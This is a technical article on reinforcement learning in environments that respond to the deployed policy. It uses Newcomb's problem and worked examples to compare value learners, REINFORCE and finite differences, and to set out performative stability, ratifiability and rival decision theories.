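# Policy search and action-value learning in environments that respond to the deployed policy

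## Policies, action values and environments that react

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Its standard theory assumes that a given action in a given situation always has the same chances of leading to each result. Some environments break this assumption because they respond to how the agent tends to behave as well as to the action it takes. Philosophers have argued about the best-known case, Newcomb's problem, since Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Machine-learning researchers took it up much later, partly because of self-driving cars and recommendation systems, whose habits people can learn.

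In Newcomb's problem a player faces two boxes. A transparent box holds a small prize. An opaque box holds either a large prize or nothing, and a predictor has already settled which. The player may take the opaque box alone or take both. Suppose the predictor knows how often the player takes one box, call that probability p, and fills the opaque box with probability p. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, set the prizes at 5 and 10. Taking one box then pays 10p on average, and taking both pays 10p + 5. So taking both pays 5 more, whatever p is. But the player's average takings are

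p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is largest at p = 1. A player who always takes one box goes home with 10, and a player who always takes both goes home with 5.

### The standard setting

At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a and receives a numerical reward r, and the environment moves to a new state s′. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent takes action a in state s. If the probabilities of the reward and next state depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). A problem with a single state is a bandit, and the version of Newcomb's problem above is a bandit with two actions.

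The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, says that discounting keeps an endless sum finite and favours reaching the goal early. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. For one-shot problems like the boxes, γ can be 0, and the return is then the payoff.

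### Learning what each action is worth

The action value q(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s now and following the current policy afterwards. If the environment reacts to the policy, the definition must also hold that reaction fixed while the action varies. In Newcomb's problem, the two action values are 10p and 10p + 5, where p is the player's reputation, which is already settled and is the same for both actions.

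An agent doesn't know q and has to estimate it. The simplest agents keep a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state and action and correct one entry after each step. An algorithm called SARSA uses the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where a′ is the action that the agent takes next and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. Q-learning replaces Q(s′, a′) with the largest entry for the new state, whichever action the agent actually goes on to take. Say the old entry is 6, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. In the new state the agent takes an action with entry 4, though a better one with entry 8 was available. SARSA aims at 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 and lowers the entry to 5.86. Q-learning aims at 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 and raises it to 6.22. In a bandit with γ = 0 there is no next state to worry about, and both rules come down to a running average of the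 payoffs that each action has brought.

Murphy explains that in a fixed MDP with a table of action values, Q-learning finds the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. SARSA does too if exploration also gradually stops. Q-learning can also learn from records of any behaviour, including that of older versions of the agent. This advantage is doubtful in an environment that reacts to the policy, because old records come from the environment that an old policy produced, which may no longer exist.

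An agent needs a rule for choosing actions from its estimated values. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest value. An ε-greedy agent does so with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries another action at random. A softmax agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where β is called the temperature. With values of 6 and 7, it picks the better action 73% of the time at β = 1 and almost always at β = 0.1. Usually ε or β shrinks during learning, so that the agent explores early and becomes nearly greedy later. In an environment that reacts to the policy, changing ε or β can also change how the environment responds, because these settings are part of the policy.

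### The policy gradient and the step that drops the environment

A second family of methods adjusts the policy directly. Let π depend smoothly on a list of parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and let J(θ) be the expected return. Policy-gradient methods estimate the gradient ∇J(θ), which points in the direction that raises J fastest, and move θ a step in that direction.

The derivation is short. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set it out for readers who work on language models, and nothing in it is special to them. Call the record of one run, with all its states, actions and rewards, a trajectory τ, and let R(τ) be its return. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses:

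P(τ) = p(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) × p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The expected return is the sum of P(τ) R(τ) over all trajectories, so its slope is the sum of R(τ) ∇P(τ). Since ∇P = P ∇log P, that sum is also an average over runs:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log P(τ) ].

The agent can estimate an average over runs by running. What remains is to work out ∇log P(τ), and here the logarithm helps by turning the product into a sum:

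∇log P(τ) = ∇log p(s₀) + Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) + Σₜ ∇log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + Σₜ ∇log p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

This is the step to mark. The standard derivation now sets every term except the policy's own to zero, on the ground that the starting state, the transitions and the rewards do not depend on θ. (Shen and colleagues treat reward as a fixed function of state and action, so they have no reward term to cancel. Random rewards, written into the trajectory as above, drop out for the same reason.) The result is

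∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ],

and the algorithm that estimates it from sampled runs is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

Textbooks tend to state the assumption in passing. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), for example, says in one sentence on the policy gradient theorem that only the policy depends on the parameters and everything else is treated as constant. The assumption is true in a fixed environment, and it makes the method practical. *Environment Parameter Gradient Theorem for Co-Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the theorem's importance to the absence of any term with the transition probabilities or their derivative. An agent can therefore estimate the gradient from its own experience without knowing how the environment works.

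In Newcomb's problem the assumption is false. The opaque box contains 10 with probability p, which depends on θ, so the reward term is not zero. REINFORCE still runs because it needs only actions and payoffs, and nothing in a single run shows that the payoffs would have been different under a slightly different policy.

The missing terms make up the response term, the part of the gradient that comes from the environment's reaction to the policy. The full gradient is the ordinary policy gradient plus this term. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives an algorithm that includes the response term.

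There is a second way to write the ordinary policy gradient, and it bears on the comparison with Q-learning. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, and those earlier rewards contribute nothing to the average, because the probabilities of the available actions always sum to one and their slopes therefore cancel. Dropping them leaves

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ].

The weight on each action is its action value, q, which SARSA estimates for the current policy. REINFORCE also credits actions according to q, but it does not store a table of q values.

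### Environments that take the policy as an argument

Bell and colleagues model environments that react to the policy in a general form, the Newcomblike decision process. It has states, actions and a discount factor like any MDP, but its transition function T(s, a, π) and reward function R(s, a, s′, π) also take the whole policy as an argument. Both may be random, and rewards are bounded. The payoff of an action can therefore depend on how likely the agent was to take it, or on what the agent would have done in some other state. From here on, "policy-dependent environment" means an environment of this form.

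Their motivating example is a self-driving car whose company randomly chooses each morning whether it will drive carefully or aggressively that day. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both. Careful driving presumably wins the trial, since fewer accidents make up for slower trips. The company then deploys a fleet of cars that always drive carefully. People learn that these cars give way, so they cut in front of them, which makes trips longer and removes some of the safety benefit. The trial correctly measured the action values for a car with a reputation for being careful only on some days, but the cars in the fleet have a reputation for always being careful.

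The predictor in this model responds to the probabilities in the policy and cannot foresee the outcome of a particular random draw. Many philosophers instead describe a predictor who forecasts the act itself with some fixed accuracy, and a player who cannot randomise unpredictably. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary MDP can represent that version, because the payoff depends on the action alone. They think their own version fits software better, because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly and anyone with its source code can work out the distribution it draws from.

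The analysis mostly covers environments in which the transition function T and reward function R change continuously with the policy. Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists, and it is often realistic, since an observer who estimates the agent's habits from a sample of its behaviour will respond continuously to them. In a fixed MDP, the return of an optimal policy from any state equals the value of the best action there. This is Bellman's optimality equation, the source of the maximum in the Q-learning rule, and it can fail when the environment depends on the policy, even continuously. In Newcomb's problem, the optimal policy always takes one box and earns 10, but the best action value under that policy is 15, for taking both.

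Some of these situations are also games in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. Game theory normally assumes that the other side responds in its own best interest, whereas a policy-dependent environment allows any response. This suits human drivers, who may misjudge small risks of large crashes and have only a rough idea of how the car behaves.

### Stable policies and optimal policies

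Two different policies now have some claim to be the solution. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, separate them with a notation that keeps apart the policy that acts and the policy to which the environment has adapted. Let M(π) be the MDP that results when an agent deploys π, and let V(π′; π) be the expected return of following π′ inside M(π). Then:

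- The deployed return of a policy is J(π) = V(π; π), its expected return in the environment that it brings about itself.
- A policy π is performatively optimal if no policy has a higher deployed return: J(π) ≥ J(π′) for every π′.
- A policy π is performatively stable if no policy does better in the environment that π has created: V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π) for every π′.

To test whether a policy π is optimal, we score a rival π′ in the environment as it responds to π′, whereas to test whether π is stable, we score π′ in the environment as it responds to π. In Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is stable because the opaque box is then empty, and a player who switched to one box would get 0 instead of 5. Always taking one box is optimal but unstable, because the opaque box is then full and a player who switched to both would get 15.

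The optimum need not lie at an extreme. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, an agent has one state and two actions, a and b, and plays a with probability θ. Action a pays 1/2 − εθ and action b pays 1/2 + εθ, where ε is a small positive number. The more often the agent plays a, the worse a pays and the better b pays. For any θ above zero b is the better action, so the only stable policy is to play b always, which earns 1/2 per step. The deployed return is

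J(θ) = θ(1/2 − εθ) + (1 − θ)(1/2 + εθ) = 1/2 + εθ − 2εθ²,

which peaks at θ = 1/4 with 1/2 + ε/8. The agent does best if it plays the worse action a quarter of the time, because that raises the pay for the better one.

In the same example, the slope has two parts. With the payoffs held fixed, shifting probability from b to a changes the return at the rate −2εθ, the gap between the two action values. This is the ordinary policy gradient with respect to θ, and following it alone drives θ to zero. The payoffs also change with θ, and the average effect of that change is ε(1 − 2θ), the response term. The two parts sum to ε(1 − 4θ), which is zero at θ = 1/4, as expected.

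In this example, the ordinary gradient leads to the stable policy and away from the optimal one. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, proves a general version of this result for gradients taken with respect to the action probabilities. The ordinary gradient offers no improvement at exactly those policies that are locally stable. "Local" means that a possible improvement in a state is weighted by how often the deployed policy visits that state, so a locally stable policy can still do worse than one that visits other states. With a single state, local and full stability are the same.

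Bell and colleagues take a closely related notion, ratifiability, from philosophy. A policy π is ratifiable if it uses only actions that have the highest q when π is in force. If this holds in every state, the ordinary theory of fixed MDPs implies that π is optimal in M(π), and so it is performatively stable. Mandal and colleagues distinguish the earlier framework from theirs on the grounds that its environment responds randomly to the policy, which in their view leaves it without a notion of equilibrium. That seems too strong, because the probabilities of the response are a definite function of π and ratifiability is effectively an equilibrium notion.

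### Three theories of rational choice

Philosophers who disagree over Newcomb's problem disagree about what to hold fixed when comparing options. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe three positions in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*.

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects. The reasoner imagines setting the action directly, cuts its links to its causes, and lets only its consequences change. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so taking both boxes is better by 5. Comparing the actions by q gives the same result.

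Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by its expected outcome conditional on the agent taking it. If a player is unsure of its own habits, taking one box is evidence that the opaque box is full, so the theory can recommend it. With Bell's predictor, the recommendation depends on that uncertainty, because a player who knows its own p learns nothing more about the box from the act. The theory then favours taking both boxes too.

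Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, evaluates whole policies. An updateless agent follows the mapping from observations to actions that would have been best before it observed anything. The agent also treats its choice as settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure matters, including in a predictor's forecast. It therefore compares 5 + 5p across values of p and takes one box.

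Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail case shows why the theory ignores observations. Newcomb's problem can't show this because the player observes nothing informative before choosing. In the blackmail case, a researcher who can predict an agent's behaviour considers releasing a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a causal reasoner pays, since $100 million is less than $150 million. An agent that would refuse even then never faces the demand, because the researcher predicts the refusal and doesn't release the virus.

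Soares and Fallenstein concede that nobody had a satisfactory formal account of the second part of Dai's theory, which concerns what would follow if a decision procedure had a different output. Policy-dependent environments avoid this problem because T and R specify what follows from each policy. If the states include everything the agent might observe, and J averages over all of it from the start, the performatively optimal policy is the one an updateless agent would follow.

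We can now ask which learning algorithms arrive at the policy an updateless agent would choose. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy as a whole, while Q-learning scores actions one at a time. But the ordinary policy gradient weights each action by the same q that Q-learning uses, which is a problem for the guess that only policy-gradient methods arrive at the updateless policy.

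## Newcomb's problem learned from action values

The table works out Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem for several values of p, the player's probability of taking one box.

| p | Value of one box (10p) | Value of both boxes (5 + 10p) | Average takings (5 + 5p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

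An agent that learns action values compares payoffs within one row of the payoff table, where the prediction is fixed and taking both boxes always earns more. To find out that a policy of one-boxing earns more, it would have to compare payoffs from different rows, because the prediction depends on its policy.

### A learner worked by hand

In this example, an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.5 starts with favourable estimates of 10 for one box and 5 for both, which are what a player earns by always making each choice. It therefore prefers one box, and p is 0.9. We set each payoff equal to its average to keep luck out of the example.

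| Round | p | Action | Payoff | Q(one box) | Q(both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | one box | 9 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | one box | 9 | 9.25 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | both (exploring) | 14 | 9.25 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | both | 6 | 9.25 | 7.75 |
| 5 | 0.9 | one box | 9 | 9.13 | 7.75 |
| 6 | 0.9 | both (exploring) | 14 | 9.13 | 10.88 |
| 7 | 0.1 | one box (exploring) | 1 | 5.06 | 10.88 |
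| 8 | 0.1 | both | 6 | 5.06 | 8.44 |

In round 3 the learner tries both boxes while it still has a one-boxer's reputation, and gets 14. It now prefers both, so p drops to 0.1, the next payoff is only 6, and it goes back to one box. The same thing starts again in round 6, but this time the learner happens to try one box while p is low. The opaque box is then nearly always empty and the payoff is 1. After that there is no way back. The estimate for both boxes sinks towards 6 and stops there, while the estimate for one box is already below that and can only fall further. The learner's average takings have gone from 9.5 a round to 5.5. (With ε = 0.1 exploration is rarer than in the table, and getting stuck takes about a hundred rounds on average.)

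The predictor bases its prediction on the learner's usual behaviour, even when the learner experiments with a different action. The experiments therefore favour taking both boxes, whether the learner usually takes one box and tries both, or usually takes both and tries one.

### Where a value learner can settle

Bell and colleagues generalize this in their Theorem 2. If the policy of a value-learning agent converges, the limit is ratifiable in every state that the agent visits infinitely often, meaning that it uses only actions that are best when it is in force. The theorem requires the agent to be greedy in the limit, so that the probability of an action with a clearly inferior estimate goes to zero. It also requires that, if the policy converges, the estimates converge to the true action values under the limiting policy.

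To prove this, suppose the policy converges and some action is worth δ less than the best one under the limiting policy. The estimated values approach the true ones, so the estimates for these two actions eventually differ by at least δ/2. A learner that is becoming greedy then takes the inferior action with a probability that shrinks to zero, so the limiting policy doesn't use it. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is worth δ = 5 less than two-boxing whatever p is, so a learner can converge only to always taking both boxes.

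Tabular Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA (which averages over the possible next actions instead of using the one taken) all meet the theorem's requirement of accurate estimates in a continuous environment. As in a fixed MDP, the agent must keep exploring, and its learning rates must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. Continuity matters because the rewards and transitions settle down as the policy does, so the learner ends up in an almost fixed MDP. The theorem also covers neural networks, provided their estimates converge to the correct values.

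The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy converges, and even in Newcomb's problem this can depend on how the learner averages. The learner in the table gives half the weight to the latest payoff, so one bad trial in round 7 was enough to make it stop one-boxing. Suppose instead that it averages over its whole history and has a long record of one-boxing at about 9 a round. A single payoff of 1 then hardly matters. Each exploratory payoff of 14 can still make it switch to two-boxing, but one or two payoffs of 6 pull the average for two-boxing back below 9, and it returns to one box. If ε stays at 0.1, it ends up preferring one box in about five rounds out of six and never stops switching. Its averages mix payoffs from different values of p, and most of its one-boxing dates from rounds when p was high. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the policy never converges, but it does mean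 that the common summary "Q-learning two-boxes" holds only for learners whose policies converge.

### Ratifiable policies always exist but can be bad

Every continuous environment has at least one ratifiable policy (Theorem 3). Freezing the environment's response to a policy π gives an ordinary MDP, which has a set of optimal policies. A policy is ratifiable if it belongs to its own set. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a policy exists because the sets meet three conditions. Each set is nonempty, because every MDP has an optimal policy. Each is convex, because mixing optimal actions within a state gives another optimal policy. And because the environment is continuous, when a sequence of policies converges, so do their frozen MDPs, and any limit of optimal policies for those MDPs is optimal for the limiting MDP. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only optimal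 policy in the frozen MDP for every p.

Without continuity there may be no ratifiable policy. Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 if the agent plays it less than half the time and 0 otherwise, while b always gives 1/2. When the agent plays a less than half the time, a is better and the agent should always play it, but b is better once the agent plays a at least half the time. Philosophers face the same problem when the options are limited to definite acts. Wolfgang Schwarz assumes that supporters of causal decision theory should accept ratifiability as a condition on rational acts, and observes that sometimes no act meets it. For those cases, he proposes a stable state of indecision, in which no option is better than staying undecided.

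A problem can also have several ratifiable policies of different quality. In a coordination game from Bell and colleagues, the agent plays against someone who follows the same policy, and earns 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b and nothing if they differ. Always playing a is ratifiable and earns 2. Always playing b earns 1 and is also ratifiable, because switching to a while the other player stays with b would earn nothing. The third ratifiable policy plays a with probability 1/3 and earns only 2/3 on average.

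Bellman's optimality equation also shows that value learning favors ratifiable policies, because the best policy in Newcomb's problem does not satisfy it. The equation becomes 5 + 5p = 5 + 10p, and the only solution is p = 0. In a fixed MDP, an agent whose policy fails the equation can improve it by switching to the better action. That argument assumes that switching does not lower the action's value. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is worth 15 to a one-boxer, but a one-boxer who switches permanently ends up with 5.

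### When exploration stops

A learner can keep one-boxing if it stops exploring. Its value estimates then need to be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking, and Theorem 5 gives the weaker conclusion that all the actions the limiting policy uses must have the same value. Bell and colleagues call such a policy weakly ratifiable. Any policy that always takes the same action is weakly ratifiable, including always taking one box.

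Suppose a purely greedy learner starts with both estimates at zero and breaks the tie in favour of one box. The predictor foresees this and fills the box, so the learner gets 10. It never tries taking both boxes, and it earns 10 every time. If it breaks the tie the other way, it earns 5 every time, so the better outcome comes from the tie-breaking rule and not from learning.

In other environments, a learner can't reach the best policy even with this kind of luck. Bell and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first, played with probability x, gives a reward of 1 − 100(x − 1/2)², and the second always gives 1 less. The best policy has x = 0.505 and an expected reward of about 0.5, but it isn't even weakly ratifiable because it uses two actions of unequal value. The only fully ratifiable policy always plays the first action and gets a reward of −24.

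### Predicting the action or predicting the policy

So far the predictor has known p but could not foresee the particular draw. Suppose instead that it forecasts the action itself and is right with probability A, whichever action the player takes. Taking one box then gives an average reward of 10A, and taking both gives 5 + 10(1 − A). Neither average depends on p, so this is an ordinary bandit. The standard guarantees for Q-learning apply, and a learner ends up taking one box if A is above 0.75.

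With A = 0.9, taking one box pays 9 and taking both pays 6, whatever the player usually does. If we rerun the earlier table with these payoffs, the exploratory attempt in round 3 brings 6 instead of 14. This raises the estimate for both boxes only from 5 to 5.5, so the learner keeps preferring one box.

A player who one-boxes with probability p earns 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p on average, whether the predictor foresees the action perfectly or knows only p. An updateless agent, which compares whole policies, therefore behaves the same way in both cases. The cases differ when a player with a fixed p draws the rarer action, because only the predictor of actions will have adjusted the box to that draw.

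The match survives when the predictor makes mistakes. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, study a predictor that reads the policy imperfectly, with prizes of 1 and 10. It forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2A − 1) + (1 − A), which is p itself when A = 1 and a coin toss when A = 1/2. The average takings are

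11 − 10A + (20A − 11)p,

and a predictor of actions with accuracy A would give the same formula. The takings rise with p when A is above 0.55. Yet against the predictor that reads the policy, both boxes are worth exactly 1 more than one box at every p and every A, so a value learner that settles will take both even when A is 1.

Aryal and colleagues built an agent that scores whole policies from a list and picks the best, instead of using action values. In their simulations, it took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below. Their framework judges each policy by its worst case over a set of hypotheses, but here the set contained only one, so the score was an ordinary average. The agent also knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start. The simulations therefore show that scoring policies gives the right answer when these are known,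 but not how an agent would learn them.

### Does reinforcement learning take one box?

People who have asked this question have given opposite answers, mainly because they assumed different predictors. Finnveden (2019), in *Formalising decision theory is hard*, argued that agreeing on the right choice in toy problems leaves most of decision theory unsolved. In the comments, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy wrote that any reinforcement learning algorithm will converge to one-boxing if it faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, because one-boxing is followed by getting the money. The agent comes to believe that taking one box causes the money to appear. Finnveden agreed, and thought that learning without a model of the environment leads to the policy of evidential decision theory in most or all situations.

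Oesterheld (2018) had argued for this view in *Doing what has worked well in the past*. The "law of effect" is psychologists' name for the tendency to repeat whatever has been followed by reward. An agent that follows this rule through a series of similar Newcomb-like problems compares the average rewards that followed each choice, which are the same averages that evidential decision theory compares.

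*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) bases an experiment on an imagined scenario in which an underwater robot and a human diver in a small submarine find two leaking oil wells and can't communicate. The robot can repair a leak or leave it. Repairing costs 2,000 if the prediction was "repair" and 4,000 if it was not, while leaving the leak costs 1,000 or 3,000 respectively. If costs are treated as negative payoffs, adding 4,000 to each payoff and dividing by 200 gives 10 or 0 for repairing and 15 or 5 for leaving the leak. These are exactly the payoffs in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, with repairing in the role of one-boxing.

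Meyer and colleagues trained a SARSA learner with ε = 0.1 for 10,000 rounds and averaged the results over 50 runs. The robot learned to repair when the prediction was very likely to match its action, and learned not to when a match was very unlikely. When the probability of a match was near 0.75, it chose at random. The two actions are worth the same at 0.75, so there was no better action to learn, although Meyer and colleagues describe this result as a failure to learn. The switch at 0.75 also shows that their simulated predictor did not respond only to p, because against such a predictor, leaving the leak would have been the better action at every accuracy.

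The same payoffs and the same kind of algorithm lead to one-boxing in one study and two-boxing in the other because the predictors differ. Oesterheld also co-wrote the paper with Bell, which notes that earlier work usually had the learner assign values to whatever it chooses, including whole policies. The learner in that paper chooses policies but assigns values to actions. If an agent records what each *policy* has earned, the law of effect favours one-boxing against either predictor.

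Kosoy made a similar distinction later in the comments on Finnveden's post, saying that the agent will converge to taking one box if the predictor learns from its past choices, and to taking both if the predictor only analyses its source code. Kosoy added that a predictor that responds to the agent's probabilities is a harder case, because an agent can hardly discover such a rule from experience. On this account, the original claim about "any" algorithm was too broad.

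A predictor that learns from past choices differs from both of the others because the player's current choice affects what the box contains in later rounds. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever the player took one box in the previous round. Taking both then gains 5 now and loses 10 in the next round, so one-boxing is better if the discount factor γ is above 1/2. This is an ordinary MDP whose state is the previous choice. The researcher Abram Demski objected in the same thread that a very impatient agent would take both boxes while wishing it were a predictable one-boxer. Kosoy replied that such an agent really prefers the immediate gain and should take both. They did not settle the disagreement, but it does not arise for a learner with γ close to 1.

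### Which predictor software is likely to face

One way to predict a program is to run a copy of it first. If the copy draws its own random numbers, it takes one box with probability p, whatever the original later does. A predictor that fills the box when the copy takes one box is then the same as the one in Bell and colleagues' model. If the copy uses the same random seed as the original, both take the same action, so the prediction is always correct.

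This detail can change the best policy as well as the action values. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes a game in which a predictor simulates the agent before hiding $3 in one of two boxes. The best policy is to pick a box at random if the agent and its simulation can randomise independently, and to take neither box if they can't.

For software that acts at random, the predictor that knows only the probabilities is usually the more realistic one, because the seed for the next decision often comes from a clock or a hardware device after the prediction. This predictor also doesn't need to understand the code. Bell and colleagues note that extracting exact probabilities from a program may be infeasible, but that anyone who can run the program can estimate them. A hundred runs are usually enough to estimate p to within 0.1.

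*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that a predictor who examines human players beforehand could plausibly reach significant accuracy, contrary to some philosophers, who have dismissed the problem as science fiction. One-boxing has the higher average payoff once accuracy exceeds 1/2 plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one. For the traditional prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, this threshold is 50.05%.

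Some programs don't randomise once deployed, so p is 0 or 1 and predicting the policy amounts to predicting the action. But a value learner has to explore before deployment. If the predictor can't foresee the exploratory draws, a learner that usually takes one box will still find the opaque box full when it tries both, and will record a payoff of 15.

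## Newcomb's problem learned by searching over policies

Bell and colleagues studied only value learners and left policy gradients for future work, so we did the following calculation for policy gradients ourselves, using their payoffs.

### Two slopes with opposite signs

The deployed return is J = 5 + 5p, so its slope is +5 at every p. This slope has two parts.

If the predictor's response is held fixed, shifting a little probability from both boxes to one box makes the player give up the transparent box slightly more often. J then changes at the rate 10p − (10p + 5) = −5, which is the ordinary policy gradient. If the player's choices are held fixed and only the predictor responds to the shift, the opaque box is full slightly more often. A full box is worth 10 to the player whichever action follows, so J changes at the rate p × 10 + (1 − p) × 10 = +10, which is the response term. The two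 terms add up to +5.

REINFORCE follows only the first part. Let p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), the usual way to keep a probability between 0 and 1. After each round, REINFORCE adds to θ the product of the learning rate, the payoff, and the slope of the log-probability of the action taken. That slope is 1 − p for taking one box and −p for taking both. At p = 0.5, four outcomes are equally likely.

| Action | Opaque box | Payoff | Push on θ |
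|---|---|---|---|
| one box | full | 10 | +5 |
| one box | empty | 0 | 0 |
| both | full | 15 | −7.5 |
| both | empty | 5 | −2.5 |

The pushes average −1.25. The true slope of J with respect to θ is 5p(1 − p), which is +1.25 here, so the average REINFORCE push has the wrong sign. Its size is right only because of these particular payoffs. Practitioners often subtract a baseline, such as the average payoff of 7.5, to make the updates less noisy. The four pushes then become +1.25, −3.75, −3.75 and +1.25, which still average −1.25.

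The next table follows both gradients from p = 0.5, with a learning rate of 1 and with every update equal to its average.

| Step | p (ordinary gradient) | J | p (full gradient) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 7.50 | 0.50 | 7.50 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 6.11 | 0.78 | 8.89 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 5.54 | 0.89 | 9.46 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 5.35 | 0.93 | 9.65 |

The REINFORCE learner's reward falls as it trains. In a fixed environment, small steps should increase the reward, so a steady fall is a useful warning that the environment is reacting to the policy.

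The ordinary gradient favours two-boxing at every p, so with small steps REINFORCE ends up two-boxing from any starting point short of p = 1. It does so more consistently than a value learner that averages over its whole history, because it uses each payoff once and keeps no record of rounds when the predictor was likely to fill the box. It moves slowly near p = 1, since at p = 0.99 the average push is only −0.05. With large steps, a lucky run of full boxes can carry p so close to 1 that the learner hardly ever takes both boxes again.

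### Measuring the return at two policies

The method of finite differences is cruder but gets the sign of the slope right. Suppose the player deploys p = 0.5 for a while and records average takings of 7.5, then deploys p = 0.6 and records 8.0. The estimated slope is 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the player should take one box more often. The method compares average takings under each policy without attributing them to individual actions, so the estimate always includes the effect of the predictor's response.

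A comparison of two policies includes the response term only if the environment has had time to adapt to each of them, so the search has to wait for the predictor. Suppose the player switches to p = 0.6 while the predictor still relies on the old reputation of 0.5. The opaque box is full half the time, so one box is worth 5 on average and both are worth 10, and the average takings are 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.0. The estimated slope is (7.0 − 7.5)/0.1 = −5, which is the ordinary policy gradient again. The self-driving car company left out the response term in the same way when it compared careful and aggressive days that other drivers couldn't tell apart.

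The method also needs many rounds to compare policies with similar payoffs. At p = 0.5 the payoff has a standard deviation of about 5.6, so distinguishing an average payoff of 8.0 from one of 7.5 with reasonable confidence takes about a thousand rounds at each policy. Comparing p = 0.2 with p = 0.8 takes about twenty rounds at each. Comparing the two pure policies takes one round each, because always one-boxing pays exactly 10 and always two-boxing pays exactly 5.

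Comparing policies that are far apart works here because J is a straight line, but it can mislead when J is curved. In the two-action example from Mandal and colleagues, where J(θ) = 1/2 + εθ − 2εθ², the policies θ = 0 and θ = 1/2 both earn 1/2. Someone who tried only those two would conclude that θ makes no difference and would miss the peak at θ = 1/4.

Finite differences are also harder to use when a policy has many parameters, because each step needs at least one extra deployment per parameter. Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) reject the method for neural networks for this reason in *Policy Evaluation Networks*.

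### When the two gradients agree

The split generalises to any problem in which a predictor draws its forecast from the agent's own policy. Let M(a, b) be the payoff for taking action a when the forecast was b. For Newcomb's problem, M is this table:

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 0 |
| Take both | 15 | 5 |

Write the policy π as a column of probabilities. The agent and the predictor draw independently, so

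J = Σ π(a) M(a, b) π(b) = πᵀMπ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of action and forecast. The policy appears twice, once for the action and once for the forecast, so the product rule gives two terms. The ordinary gradient is Mπ, which is the list of action values. The response term is Mᵀπ, which lists the average payoff that goes with each forecast. The full gradient is (M + Mᵀ)π.

At p = 0.5, Mπ is (5, 10), so taking both boxes is ahead by 5. Mᵀπ is (12.5, 2.5), so a forecast of one-boxing is worth 10 more to the player than a forecast of two-boxing. (Only differences between the entries matter, because the probabilities must sum to one.)

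If M is symmetric, Mᵀπ equals Mπ and the full gradient is twice the ordinary one, so REINFORCE climbs J at half the speed. The coordination game from the previous section, which pays 2 when both sides choose a, 1 when both choose b and nothing otherwise, has a symmetric M. If the agent plays a with probability x, the ordinary slope is 3x − 1 and the full slope is 6x − 2. Both are negative when x is below 1/3, so an agent that starts there ends up always playing b and earns 1 instead of 2, whichever gradient it follows. Including the response term corrects the direction of each step, but the agent can still end up at a local maximum of J that is lower than the global one.

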